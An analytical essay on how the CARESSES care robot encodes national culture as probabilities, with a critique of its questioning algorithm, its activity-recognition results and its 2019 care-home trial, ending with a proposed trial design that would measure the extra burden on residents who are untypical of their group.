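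Other categories may predict values better than nationality. Taras and colleagues found that occupation accounted for about half of the variation in power distance, but only 13 per cent of the variation in masculinity, compared with 18.5 per cent for country. In the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), Taras also says he could predict a person's cultural values fairly accurately from their income. But his evidence concerns group averages, so this claim risks the ecological fallacy too. A robot that treated all bus drivers alike would still stereotype them by class.

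### When a weak guess is better than none

Defenders of national information can reply that being wrong about 31 per cent of people is better than being wrong about half of them. Bruno and colleagues want a robot to start from national information and refine it, rather than learn a culture from scratch. If a wrong guess does little harm and the robot has no better information, even a small improvement is worth having.

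The improvement may be very small, however. In the example about distance, a robot with no information about the user's group would stop at 110 centimetres, and its typical error would be about 22 centimetres. Using the group's average would reduce the typical error to 20 centimetres, a difference few users would notice.

One observation of the user would help much more. Suppose a person's preferred distance varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Statisticians combine two estimates by weighting each by one divided by its variance, which here means 1/100 for the observation and 1/400 for the group average. The observation therefore gets four-fifths of the total weight and the group average one-fifth. If a user from the first group steps back to 140 centimetres, the robot's new estimate should be (4 × 140 + 100) / 5, or 132 centimetres.

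The defence also works better for customs than for values. Taras and colleagues acknowledge that country may be the best guide to language and customs, and greetings are customs. A count of how many Germans shake hands is based on individual Germans, so a robot can use it as a first guess without inferring personal traits from national scores, which Hofstede warns against. Trovato's experiment supports this, since participants' answers moved the robot towards what earlier studies had found about German greetings. A robot that had started with those studies would probably have given its first visitors fewer unwanted bows, though it would still have needed to remember which visitors preferred a hug.

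## The CARESSES care robot: how it stored culture as probabilities

*Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2022) uses the example of a wedding to explain why the CARESSES project needed a different kind of cultural information from Hofstede's scores. An Italian, a Greek, an Indian and a Swede may each picture something different when they hear the word "wedding", and Hofstede's five or six numbers per country cannot describe the difference.

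In 2019, Bruno and colleagues published the project's solution, which stored culture as a large set of statements, such as "eats biscuits at breakfast", each with a probability for each nationality. They argued that this avoids stereotypes because a probability of 0.7 allows for the 30 per cent of people the statement doesn't describe. In an early paper on the project, they had described national culture as only a "hint" about a user's cultural identity. Whether the robot uses it only as a hint depends on what it does with the probabilities.

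### Three layers of information

The robot keeps its information in an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations among them. The first layer contains concepts such as tea, lasagne, card games and tatami (Japanese straw mats), without linking them to any culture. Ideally it covers every culture in the world, whatever the user's nationality. An elderly English woman probably doesn't sleep on a tatami, but if she does, the robot can record this only if it already has the concept. *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an Indian user who dislikes Bollywood films. A robot with information only about Indian cinema could make little use of learning that this user is a fan of Clint Eastwood.

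The second layer has a set of entries for each national culture. Each entry has a *likeliness*, a number from 0 to 1 that should equal p(a | C), the probability that statement a holds for somebody who belongs to culture C. The designers chose the unusual word "likeliness" because many of the numbers are experts' judgements rather than statistics. They used five levels: very low (0.05), low (0.1), medium (0.2), high (0.4) and very high (0.7).

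These labels can mislead, because the designers estimate that six people in ten do not have a habit rated "high". The scale also has no level for habits that nearly everybody shares. Eating breakfast is rated "very high" for Italians, Germans and Japanese, so the robot gives it a probability of 0.7 for all three, which is probably too low.

The designers preferred rough levels because precise statistics on such habits are hard to find, while the literature and the web offer plenty of approximate information. For their first test, they estimated the values from online documents. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* describes a later version in which nursing experts helped set them. Sgorbissa and colleagues print a sample of the experts' guidelines, with a source for each. Under one guideline, the robot should talk to English women about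 hobbies such as bridge, choirs and book clubs. Its likeliness is high, and its only source is scenarios that the project's own nursing researchers had written.

Descriptions of a country's customs tend to focus on what is distinctive, so probabilities based on them may exaggerate the differences between countries. Using probabilities allows for variation within a group, but the estimate of that variation can still be wrong.

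The third layer describes the user. Carers and relatives can fill in some of it before the robot starts work, and the robot adds the rest, mainly by asking questions. A clear yes sets the person's own likeliness to 1, a clear no sets it to 0, and an answer such as "sometimes" gives a value in between. In *Culturally-Competent Human-Robot Verbal Interaction*, Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues give the example of an imaginary Englishwoman, Dorothy Smith. Ham at breakfast has a high likeliness for the English and miso soup a low one, but Dorothy never eats ham and has miso soup every morning, so her own entries are 0 for ham and 1 for miso soup.

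When the third layer has an entry, the robot uses it instead of the national one. This is the design's main protection for someone like Mr Sen. Once he has told the robot that he eats fish, a high likeliness of vegetarianism among Hindus no longer affects his lunch.

The robot never changes the second layer in response to what users tell it. Khaliq, Köckemann and colleagues (2018), in *Culturally aware Planning and Execution of Robot Actions*, explain that it draws conclusions from a conversation only about the individual, not the culture. Grundy, by contrast, changed its stereotypes slightly after each correction. The CARESSES rule prevents one unusual resident from distorting the robot's assumptions about everybody else. But if the value for vegetarianism is far too high, the robot keeps applying it to new Hindu residents until a person edits it.

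### How the robot chooses its questions

To keep the robot from asking its questions in random order, Bruno and colleagues arranged the statements for each culture in a tree, with general habits above more specific ones. "Has breakfast" is above "drinks tea at breakfast", which is above "drinks green tea at breakfast". Without this order, the robot might ask Mrs Smith about lasagne for breakfast before finding out whether she has breakfast at all.

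1. Among the statements for which it has no answer from the user, it finds the one with the highest likeliness for the user's nationality.
2. It checks whether it has an answer to the more general statement directly above. If not, it moves up the tree until it reaches a statement whose parent the user has already dealt with.
3. It asks about that statement and stores the answer in the user's own layer.
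4. It returns to the first step.

Suppose green tea ranks highest, and the robot has no information about Mrs Smith's mornings. It moves up past tea to a more general topic and asks whether she usually has breakfast. If she does, it can then ask about tea.

If Mrs Smith says no, one version uses *pruning*, dropping every question below a negative answer, so it asks her nothing more about breakfast. The other version keeps the questions because people are often inconsistent in conversation. Someone who says they "never have breakfast" may have coffee and a biscuit at eight every morning.

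### How one answer changes other guesses

This procedure wrongly assumes that each user has one fixed nationality and that habits are unrelated. Ham and cheese are both common at breakfast in Germany and both uncommon in Italy, so a user who eats one is more likely to eat the other. To account for this, Bruno and colleagues added a Bayesian network, as Rehm's team had done for its beer garden. Nationality is at the root, with a link to every habit. An answer about one habit changes the estimate of the user's nationality, which in turn changes the estimates for all the habits the robot has not yet asked about.

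The researchers imagine an Italian woman from Alto Adige, a German-speaking province in northern Italy. The robot could start by giving her a probability of 0.7 of being Italian, 0.3 of being German and 0 of being Japanese. Suppose that ham at breakfast has a likeliness of 0.05 for Italians and 0.4 for Germans. Before the robot asks, its estimate that she eats ham is

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.155

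If she says yes, the probability that she is German becomes the German part of this sum divided by the whole:

(0.3 × 0.4) / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

If cheese has the same values as ham, its estimate also started at about 0.16. It now becomes

0.23 × 0.05 + 0.77 × 0.4 ≈ 0.32

One answer has doubled the estimate for cheese, so the robot will ask about cheese sooner. A "no" would have changed the estimates much less, lowering "German" from 0.30 to 0.21 and cheese from 0.16 to 0.12, because most Germans in the example don't eat ham at breakfast either.

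If she says yes to cheese as well, the probability of "German" rises to 0.96. Suppose that celebrating Pentecost Monday, a public holiday in Germany but not in Italy, has a likeliness of 0.05 for Italians and 0.7 for Germans. Her answers about ham and cheese then raise the robot's estimate that she celebrates it from about 0.25 to 0.68, although she has only said that she likes a savoury breakfast.

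The network gives the second yes too much weight because it treats ham and cheese as independent signs of nationality. People of any nationality who put ham on their bread often add cheese. Apart from the links between a habit and its more specific forms, one answer can affect another only through nationality. The network therefore treats an untypical answer as evidence of a different nationality, even if the real cause of the answer is taste, income or a doctor's advice.

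Sgorbissa and colleagues regard this as a strength. In one of their examples, a robot learns that Mrs Chaterjee, an Indian woman, likes playing bridge, and raises its estimates of how likely she is to enjoy card games and English hobbies in general. In a demonstration, an actor playing an Indian user called Kabir mentioned wearing a kimono, and the robot later used what he had said about clothes and hobbies in choosing to ask him about Japanese breakfasts. The question did no harm and could have been a good guess. But Kabir may simply have owned a kimono, and the robot had replaced one national pattern with another.

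The researchers use starting values of 0.7 and 0.3 for users with a mixed background, such as a woman who is partly Italian and partly German, but the network treats these values as the probabilities that she is entirely Italian or entirely German. As she answers more questions, the estimate tends to settle on one nationality. If she eats a German breakfast and keeps Italian holidays, each answer about breakfast makes the robot's estimates about her holidays worse.

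The zero for "Japanese" is even more rigid. Any number multiplied by zero is zero, so the probability would stay at zero even if she reported fifty Japanese habits. The robot would still record each habit in her own layer, but it would not use them to guess whether she had others. Replacing the zero with a small positive number would solve this.

### What the questionnaire test showed

Bruno and colleagues tested the method without a robot. They shared their 122 questions, mainly through social networks, and 124 Italians and 35 Germans answered each with "yes", "rather yes than no", "rather no than yes" or "no". The researchers then replayed each person's answers to several versions of the program and counted how many questions each version needed to find a given share of that person's positive answers. They ran every version 20 times per person because the program chooses at random between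 equally likely statements.

Asking about the most likely habits first was consistently faster than asking in random order, and adding the Bayesian network made it slightly faster. The network with pruning found half of a person's positive answers with fewer than half as many questions as random order required, and all of them with about 60 per cent as many.

For example, if someone would answer yes to 40 of the 122 questions, asking in random order takes about 60 questions on average to find 20 of those yes answers and about 120 to find all 40. The network with pruning would find 20 in fewer than 30 questions and all 40 in about 72.

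However, the figure for finding every positive answer covers only the people for whom pruning lost nothing. They made up 35 per cent of the Italians and 26 per cent of the Germans, or roughly 52 of the 159 respondents. For everybody else, the program dropped at least one question to which the person would have said yes. The losses were usually small, and in 94 per cent of tests the program still found at least 80 per cent of the positive answers. But with pruning, the robot would never learn of a habit that contradicts a person's general answer.

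A different version avoided the losses by treating a yes as a probability of 0.8 instead of certainty, "rather yes than no" as 0.6, "rather no than yes" as 0.4 and a no as 0.2. A no about breakfast lowered the priority of questions about coffee without removing them. This version needed on average about five fewer questions than the network without pruning, and about one fewer than the network with pruning, to find 80 per cent of the Italians' positive answers. It also found every positive answer in the end, so it seems clearly the best of the designs.

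It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from information about nationality. Random order is a weak baseline because it ignores that some habits are common everywhere. A program that asked everyone the same questions, starting with the most popular habits across all three countries, might have done nearly as well. The results give this some support, since the network still beat random order when it started with no information about nationality, and even when it assumed at the start that an Italian or a German was probably Japanese. The likeliness values helped much more with holidays, which differ sharply between countries, than with sport, which doesn't.

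The measure favoured typical people. It rewarded the program for finding positive answers quickly, but not for learning that a particular Italian does not eat biscuits at breakfast. Such negative answers are the most important for avoiding stereotyping, because they stop the robot from acting on a default that doesn't fit.

The researchers also checked whether the network could identify nationality from the answers. In more than 85 per cent of tests, it eventually settled on the nationality the person had declared, regardless of its initial estimate. This was easier than it would be in ordinary conversation because some questions were about national holidays, such as the birthday of the Emperor of Japan.

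This convergence, which Bruno and colleagues count as a success, is a doubtful aim for a care robot. If the network had correctly identified the Germans living in Italy as German, its estimates would have moved away from the Italian description, which generally suited them better. The robot would serve such people better if it predicted their habits well without ever determining their nationality.

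### Using culture to interpret what a user is doing

The same research group used likeliness values to help a robot recognise activities. In *Culture as a Sensor?*, by Chiang, Bruno and colleagues, a robot photographs a person at home to identify whether they are eating, cooking, sleeping, showering, reading or performing *puja*, a Hindu prayer ritual. Commercial image software makes a first guess. A Bayesian network then combines this guess with the hour, the user's nationality and the type of room, inferred from objects in the picture. For example, the network takes into account that Japanese people usually shower in the evening and English people in the morning.

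The cultural information made no useful difference on photographs from the internet. The image software and the full system each got 91.25 per cent of the clearer pictures right, and on a more varied set the software alone did slightly better, at 92.85 per cent against 91.43. But when a robot took its own pictures of volunteers in a flat in Genoa, the full system was right 70.4 per cent of the time and the software alone 42.3 per cent. The additional information corrected the software in 30.1 per cent of cases and introduced an error in 2 per cent.

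Chiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to cultural information, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of culture from that of context. Unlike the image software, the full system could use the room and the time of day. A person standing by a cooker at noon is probably cooking, whatever their nationality. To measure what nationality added, the researchers would have needed a third system that used the room and the time but not the user's country.

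The test also left out people with unusual routines. In every trial, the researchers entered the most likely hour for the activity, so no trial included, for example, someone cooking at midnight. They acknowledge assuming that all users matched their national culture perfectly, which people rarely do, and suggest adding the personal layer from the 2019 design to correct for this.

Chiang and colleagues argue that the system avoids stereotypes because it treats activities that are untypical of a culture as less probable but not impossible. This is true, but the system then needs stronger evidence to recognise what an untypical user is doing. Suppose an Englishwoman who has converted to Hinduism is praying before a small shrine in her living room, and the stored values for English users are 0.4 for reading there and 0.05 for prayer. To recognise that she was praying, the system would need an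 image that favoured prayer over reading by more than eight to one, which a clear image could do but a blurred one might not.

The consequences could be more serious than a misunderstanding about prayer. Sgorbissa and colleagues ask whether a person lying on the floor is an emergency, and say the answer may depend on whether there is a tatami mat. A robot that expected Japanese users to sleep on the floor would raise fewer false alarms, but it might take longer to recognise that one of them had fallen. The nurse who discounted a patient's moaning made the same kind of mistake.

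### Storing a distribution and acting on its likeliest value

In the second layer, the British entries contain separate likelinesses for waving, bowing and the namaste as greetings. When the robot has to greet a British user it has never met, it compares these numbers and waves, because waving has the highest likeliness.

Khaliq and colleagues demonstrated this with three actors. The robot stopped one metre from each, spoke English at its normal volume, and then waved to "John", made the namaste to "Kabir" and bowed to "Kenji". Distance and volume were the same for all three because the project's guidelines gave no reason to vary them by culture, and the researchers deliberately left out behaviour that seemed to depend more on personal preference. This restraint is sensible, but for greetings the robot behaved exactly as it would have with a table of one gesture per country, like the one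 Hussain and colleagues gave their conference robot.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 per cent of British users like a robot to wave, 35 per cent prefer a handshake and 25 per cent prefer a nod. A robot that stores all three figures accurately represents how British users differ. But if it always chooses the likeliest greeting, it waves to every new British user, even though 60 per cent of them would prefer something else. Its behaviour doesn't reflect the variation, and would be the same if the figures were 90, 5 and 5.

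If the robot must guess and all mistakes are equally bad, the most likely value is the best choice. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, as Lugrin's virtual figures did, would not help. Suppose a new user has a 40 per cent chance of preferring a wave, 35 per cent a handshake and 25 per cent a nod. A robot that always waved would satisfy the user 40 per cent of the time, while one that chose greetings at random in those proportions would do so only about 35 per cent of the time (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²).

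Some mistakes are worse than others, and the robot can sometimes ask instead of guessing. Suppose 60 per cent of a group would welcome a hug, and an unwanted hug is ten times as bad as missing a welcome one. Hugging everybody has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4 per person, while hugging nobody has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The robot should therefore not hug a new user, even though most of the group would welcome it. It should hug only if the probability that the person would welcome it is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The highest level on the CARESSES scale is 0.7, so with these weights no national entry could justify a hug, and the robot would have to ask.

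To make this calculation, a robot needs probabilities rather than a single typical value, and an estimate of how bad each mistake would be. The second layer supplies the probabilities, but the designers would have to add the estimate. A planner that simply takes the entry with the highest likeliness would not use the estimate.

The same preference for likely values affects users who choose for themselves. The project's humanoid robot, Pepper, has a tablet that can display only a few options at a time, starting with those with the highest likeliness. For an English user, feeding a pet comes before viewing autumn leaves, which is more popular in Japan. Bruno and colleagues point out that an Englishwoman can still ask the robot for the direction of Mecca, but they treat this as a service that the developers added for a different culture. An English Muslim who prays five times a day may have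 to search the menu for it.

### Whether later corrections are enough

The designers answer such objections by saying that every guess can be corrected. Bruno and colleagues write that the robot uses national information only to learn about the individual more quickly, and does not simply apply it to the user. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management* likewise calls the stored probabilities "only initial guesses". In that version, the robot tells Mrs Smith that many English people love tea and asks whether she does. If she says no, the robot has said nothing false about her and no longer needs the default.

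This is a good answer when the robot asks before it acts, and the design makes asking easy because every topic comes with a question, such as "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?" for physical distance. It is weaker for greetings. In Kabir's demonstration, the robot made the namaste before he had said anything. Under ADORE, the project's procedure for revising behaviour, it should then have observed his reaction, but Sgorbissa and colleagues report that the software ignored this kind of observation "for the moment". The robot would therefore have greeted Kabir the same way the next day even if he had looked uncomfortable.

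Users also had few ways to volunteer a correction. In the version that Bruno, Menicatti and colleagues describe, the robot sometimes invited Kabir to speak freely about a subject and waited until he had finished, but did not process what he had said. It changed what it had stored about him only when he directly answered a direct question. The researchers had a good reason for this, since speech recognition was unreliable and a misheard remark could have put a false statement in his personal layer. But it meant that users usually had to wait for the robot to ask the right question before they could correct it.

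For an untypical user, this could take a long time. The robot asks Mrs Smith about ham and Christmas before it asks about miso soup and the Emperor's birthday, so it asks last about the habits in which she differs most from other English people. By 2021 the system had 2,470 topics, which would take about four months to cover at twenty questions a day. She could speed this up by mentioning miso soup herself, since certain words make the robot change the subject, but a user who finds conversation difficult might not.

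Asking about likely habits first is efficient for most people. If only one English person in twenty eats miso soup at breakfast, asking about it would waste the time of the other nineteen. But users with unusual habits wait longer for the robot to ask about them, much as Wagner's firefighter robot gave nearly all its bad service to the exceptions. A designer could reduce this delay by having the robot ask every user a few questions at the start. These would be questions that matter a great deal to people who answer unexpectedly, such as whether they pray during the day or dislike being touched.

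Recchiuto and Sgorbissa want to extend the model to gender, age, disability and sexual orientation, again relying on probabilities to prevent stereotyping. They do not propose a rule for combining groups, which the extension would need because a 72-year-old Italian who uses a wheelchair belongs to at least three groups whose habits may differ.

Two of the three stories about imaginary users work without any group probabilities. Michele's robot hands him things from the right because his left arm is paralysed. Andrea, who is non-binary, is pleased with a supermarket robot because it asks how to address them. The third user, Mayra, has moved from Sri Lanka to Genoa, where she looks after three children and has had trouble finding a job. Her robot suggests a local organisation where women meet to share their experiences of cooking. In the story she is delighted and makes a friend, but another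 woman in her position might have preferred help finding work.

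## The CARESSES robot in care homes: what it said and what the trial found

Each probability in the CARESSES robot is attached to a human-written statement. Experts in transcultural nursing supplied the statements for English, Indian and Japanese users. In 2019, a controlled trial tested the robot with care home residents who identified with those cultures.

Sgorbissa and colleagues explain that the experts wrote scripts of everyday situations, which roboticists checked against what the robot could do. The experts then drew guidelines from the scripts and revised them after comments from independent experts and observations in care homes. Bruno and colleagues had also planned to use filmed encounters between older people in sheltered housing and their carers, "carefully analysed to avoid stereotypic notions".

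Observation can show that nobody follows a supposed custom, but it can't easily distinguish a culture's customs from the routines of a particular care home. Under two of the sample guidelines, the robot exercises with Japanese residents in mid-morning and sings with them in mid-afternoon. The singing guideline is based only on observation. If the experts watched a home where staff lead singing every afternoon, the guideline may describe that home's timetable, and English residents with the same timetable might sing just as often.

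Under another guideline, the robot nods by moving its head from side to side for Indian users and up and down for English ones. The Indian residents in the trial lived in England, and one who had grown used to English nods might have taken the side-to-side movement for a no.

### Scripts in which every guess succeeds

In Mrs Christou's script, the robot hugs her before asking how she would like to be addressed. The experts justify the question by noting that Greek Cypriot culture is very similar to that of Greece, where people respect hierarchy and accept some inequality. The robot therefore applies a generalisation about Greece to a woman from Cyprus who has spent most of her life in Britain. Bruno and colleagues call the hug a "proper" greeting and credit it to the robot's cultural sensitivity, which they define as involving negotiation. The robot has better grounds for hugging her again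 at the end of the script, because she returned the first hug.

In Mrs Yamada's script, the robot offers her a video call, and she replies that she may try it later, that she doesn't know how, and that she would like a manual. The robot tells her to name the person she wants to call and encourages her to try, without waiting or giving her a manual. The experts attribute her request to Japan's uncertainty avoidance. They also write that she is frightened of unknown technology, though nothing she says expresses fear.

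A different generalisation would have led to the opposite response. The same script has the robot avoid direct questions, apparently because the experts expected a Japanese woman to prefer indirect speech. If she does, "maybe later" could well have been a polite refusal, in which case the robot should have dropped the subject. We can't tell what she meant from either national generalisation, but the robot could have found out by offering her the manual.

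Both women end up content in the scripts because the same experts wrote the robot's guesses and the women's replies. The scripts were useful for working out what the robot had to be able to do, but they could not test its assumptions, which would have required a version in which Mrs Christou steps back from the hug.

### The question about the war

In one conversation, a CARESSES robot asked an elderly British man about his hardest experience of the Second World War. Mansouri and Taylor objected that the robot had assumed he was interested in the war because he was British, and had asked bluntly about what might have been the most traumatic time of his life.

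The Second World War was one of the robot's standard topics. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) lists it with football, Hollywood films and Western music as a subject that English users were likely to value. The English residents in the trial were 84 on average, so a typical one was about four when the war began and ten when it ended. Many people of that age have something to say about it. But the trial accepted residents as young as 65, born about nine years after the war, and Indian and Japanese residents in their eighties had lived through it too.

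The objection applies more to the question's wording than to its topic. "Do you like talking about the war years?" would have let the man decline. The robot's question about his hardest experience assumes that he had a hard war and is willing to describe it to a machine. Recchiuto, Papadopoulos and colleagues write in *Designing an Experimental and a Reference Robot* (2019) that the robot never takes a cultural assumption for granted and always asks for confirmation. Unless the robot had already asked whether he wanted to discuss the war, its question broke that rule.

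The likeliness score could not have prevented this, because it doesn't measure how painful a topic might be for people who don't welcome it. The robot's choice of films has the same problem. In a sample conversation, it offers Mrs Smith *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, which is about British prisoners of war in a Japanese camp, and the designers mark this as culturally appropriate. The suggestion could distress the daughter of such a prisoner.

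The designers also wanted the robot to make its cultural knowledge obvious. It tells Mrs Smith that "English people are generally tolerant about other people's preferences" before asking what she likes to eat. It tells a Hindu user that Hinduism has numerous gods and goddesses, and he agrees. Neither remark is insulting, but a resident who heard many like them might feel about the robot as Noriko did about Mary, the acquaintance in Blum's example who kept mentioning that Noriko was Japanese.

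### How the designers removed the cultural knowledge

To test whether cultural knowledge helped, the researchers compared the robot with a second one that lacked it. Both were Pepper robots that could chat, play music and films, set up games and make video calls. Recchiuto and colleagues changed the comparison robot's software in five ways.

- It gave every topic the same probability, whatever the user's culture.
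- It used only general sentences and none written for a particular culture.
- It stopped each line of conversation at a fixed level of detail. It could discuss festivals, for example, but not Diwali.
- It chose greetings, speaking volume, distance and suggestions at random until it learned the user's preference.
- It had no Bayesian network, so an answer about one subject did not change its guesses about others.

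The designers chose at random because a robot with supposedly neutral manners might have had the manners of the engineers who built it. But random choice has odd results in the sample conversation, where the comparison robot greets Mrs Smith with "Namaste auntie", comes close to her and speaks loudly. It later suggests the Japanese film *Rashomon* and asks whether she likes Japanese food.

If a bow, a wave and a namaste are equally likely, an English resident gets another culture's greeting two times out of three. The trial therefore compared a robot that usually followed the customs of the resident's group with one that usually didn't. It did not test a robot that began with a small nod and asked what the resident preferred, which is the more realistic alternative to national defaults.

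The comparison robot also had less to talk about. If residents preferred the other robot, it might have been because its conversations were longer and more detailed, rather than because it suited their culture. The trial could have separated these explanations by giving the comparison robot equally detailed conversation about subjects popular in all three cultures.

*The CARESSES study protocol* (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020) states that neither robot adjusted to the individual in the first week and that both began to do so in the second. For its first three sessions, the culturally competent robot therefore had culture-specific knowledge but hardly any knowledge about the individual user. Its designers had warned that this combination would produce stereotyped representations of people.

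### Who took part

The researchers aimed to recruit 45 residents, 15 from each culture, and divide them equally among the culturally competent robot, the comparison robot and usual care without a robot. Staff at eight homes in England and one in Japan nominated 134 residents. Screening for memory problems, aggression and frailty left 99 eligible. Of these, 45 agreed to take part, but ten dropped out before the sessions began. Of those who declined, 14 cited tiredness, the most common reason, and only three objected to the idea of robots in care homes.

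The remaining 35 started the trial. Two people using the comparison robot withdrew, one after a single session and the other after two. The final analysis covered 33 people aged 65 to 98, of whom 15 identified mainly as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve had used the culturally competent robot, eleven had used the comparison robot and ten had received usual care. With only three Japanese participants, the trial provides almost no evidence about Japanese residents.

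The researchers randomly assigned people to groups balanced by gender. They did not tell the residents or the care staff which robot was which. Each robot user had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. The first session was for training. In the others, residents used the robot as much or as little as they liked while researchers monitored them by camera from nearby.

Groups this small can differ even when people are allocated to them at random. Six of the twelve people with the culturally competent robot had a professional or college education, compared with one of the ten in usual care. One of the twelve described themselves as very or extremely religious, compared with five of the ten.

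### What changed in two weeks

Residents answered a general health questionnaire, the SF-36, before and after the two weeks. It gives scores from 0 to 100, and higher is better. They also completed a loneliness scale that runs from 8 to 32, on which higher is worse. Robot users rated their robot's cultural competence from 0 to 28 after each week. These are the average scores at the first and second measurement:

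| Measure | Culturally competent robot | Comparison robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Freedom from emotional limits on daily activities | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Social functioning | 83.3 → 74.0 | 77.3 → 79.5 | 86.3 → 76.3 |
| Mental health total | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| General health | 70.4 → 59.2 | 59.5 → 59.1 | 72.0 → 70.0 |
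| Loneliness | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Perceived cultural competence | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

Papadopoulos and colleagues' main finding was that emotional wellbeing, after adjusting for starting scores, differed significantly between the culturally competent robot group and the usual care group (p = 0.019), and between the two robot groups combined and the usual care group (p = 0.031). Changes in loneliness and physical health were not significant.

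Most of the difference in wellbeing came from the residents without a robot, whose average score fell by 15 points. The average for residents with the culturally competent robot rose by six points, but this increase was not statistically significant on its own. The spread of scores among residents without a robot more than doubled, which suggests that a few of them became much unhappier. Three people dropping 50 points each would account for nearly the whole fall. The researchers acknowledge that some may have been disappointed to see their neighbours receive a robot. Robot users also had more human attention, since researchers visited, trained and helped them.

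The researchers compared the culturally competent robot with usual care on twelve outcomes and found a significant difference only in emotional wellbeing (p = 0.019). If the robot had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹²). The outcomes overlap, so 46 per cent is only a rough guide, but the p-value is weaker evidence here than it would be in a trial with one planned comparison.

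The comparison between the two robots is the most relevant to cultural adaptation, and it is inconclusive. The clearest evidence in favour of cultural knowledge is that people with the comparison robot reported that emotional problems limited their daily activities far more by the end (p = 0.041). But the SF-36 measures this with three yes-or-no questions, so the change amounts to a net nine answers among eleven people. The direct comparison between the robots on this scale gave p = 0.066.

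The researchers also report a nearly significant difference between the robots in the mental health total (p = 0.065). However, their results table gives the same figure for the culturally competent robot against usual care, so one of the two labels must be wrong. In contrast, social functioning fell with the culturally competent robot and rose slightly with the comparison robot.

Residents rated the two robots' cultural competence almost equally, with the culturally competent robot 1.15 points ahead out of 28 after two weeks. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 1.9 points in the comparison robot's favour to 4.2 in the culturally competent robot's. Total ratings rose by 1.6 points for the culturally competent robot and 1.8 for the comparison robot, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the culturally competent robot's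 ratings improved more overall. Both robots' ratings may have risen because the robots began to learn about individuals in the second week, or because residents had had more time to get used to them.

The two withdrawals add to the uncertainty. If those residents left because they disliked the comparison robot, excluding them made that robot look better than it was. The protocol specified an analysis of everyone in their originally assigned groups, but the published results cover only the 33 who finished.

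The University of Bedfordshire's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) announced that users of the culturally competent robot "saw a significant improvement in their mental health". The significant result was a difference between these users and a comparison group whose wellbeing had fallen. In the same announcement, Sgorbissa said the team had shown that such robots can relieve loneliness, which the trial did not establish. The trial paper concludes more carefully that the results give cautious support for using robots alongside existing care, and that larger and longer studies are needed.

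### Why the averages cannot reveal stereotyping

The trial can show that a robot of this kind was practical in care homes and that its users' average wellbeing did not fall over two weeks. A larger trial could show whether cultural knowledge improves average wellbeing. But even if the average rose substantially, the robot could still treat residents badly when they differ from their cultural group.

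The trial's average rating of 22.4 out of 28 could have come from twelve residents who were all fairly satisfied. But the average would be nearly the same, 22.25, if nine residents found the robot's assumptions accurate and rated it 24, while the other three found them wrong and rated it 17. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to measure how closely each resident matched the robot's assumptions.

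The trial also recruited people for whom the assumptions were likely to work. Each resident had to identify mainly with one of the three cultures, which left out anyone who felt equally English and Indian. Fourteen participants were Hindu. If they were all among the 15 Indian residents, as seems likely, at most one Indian resident was not Hindu, so the trial could hardly have shown how the robot treated Indian Christians or Muslims.

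No one can now count the robot's wrong guesses from its recordings either, because Papadopoulos and colleagues planned to protect residents' privacy by discarding the robots' visual and audio data and keeping only the number of interactions. The researchers interviewed residents afterwards, and Irena Papadopoulos reported that most were positive but some criticised the interactions. She attributed the criticism mainly to poor speech recognition. That is plausible, but if a resident complained that the robot kept talking about the wrong things, the cause could have been either a misheard word or a bad assumption.

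*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, lists design based on stereotypes and care that ignores culture as separate hazards. The CARESSES questionnaire on cultural competence addresses the second hazard. A robot could score well on it by greeting most Indian residents correctly, even if it kept offering Bollywood films to the one who dislikes them.

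### Comparing typical and untypical residents

A trial could detect stereotyping by comparing the errors the robot makes with typical members of a group to those it makes with untypical members of the same group.

1. Before residents meet a robot, an interviewer asks about the greetings, foods, topics and activities on which the robot has cultural defaults. Nobody enters the answers into the robot.
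2. The researchers calculate the share of the defaults that are true of each resident. People with a high share count as typical and those with a low share as untypical. If most of a group has a low share, the robot's description of the group is wrong.
3. They randomly assign typical and untypical residents to a robot with cultural defaults or to one that has equally detailed conversation but begins neutrally and asks.
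4. They count how often each robot acts on something false about the resident, and whether it repeats the mistake after a correction. They record serious errors, such as an unwanted hug, separately from trivial ones.

Counting errors against the earlier interview matters because a polite resident may accept a wrong greeting without complaint. The following numbers are invented, and show errors per session:

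| Robot | Typical residents | Untypical residents | Average if 80% are typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cultural defaults | 2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Neutral start, then asks | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On average, the robot with cultural defaults makes fewer errors. But untypical residents have eight errors per session instead of five, so they pay for the improvement that the others enjoy. The extra burden on them is the gap between the two kinds of resident with the first robot, minus the same gap with the second:

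(8 − 2) − (5 − 5) = 6 errors per session

If this number were close to zero in a real trial, the cultural defaults would not place an extra burden on untypical residents. A designer might accept a small burden if the errors were trivial and the robot stopped making them after one correction. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) argues that evaluations of care robots should measure burden and recovery as well as accuracy. For an untypical resident, the burden includes every correction she has to make, and recovery can mean how soon the robot no longer needs correcting.

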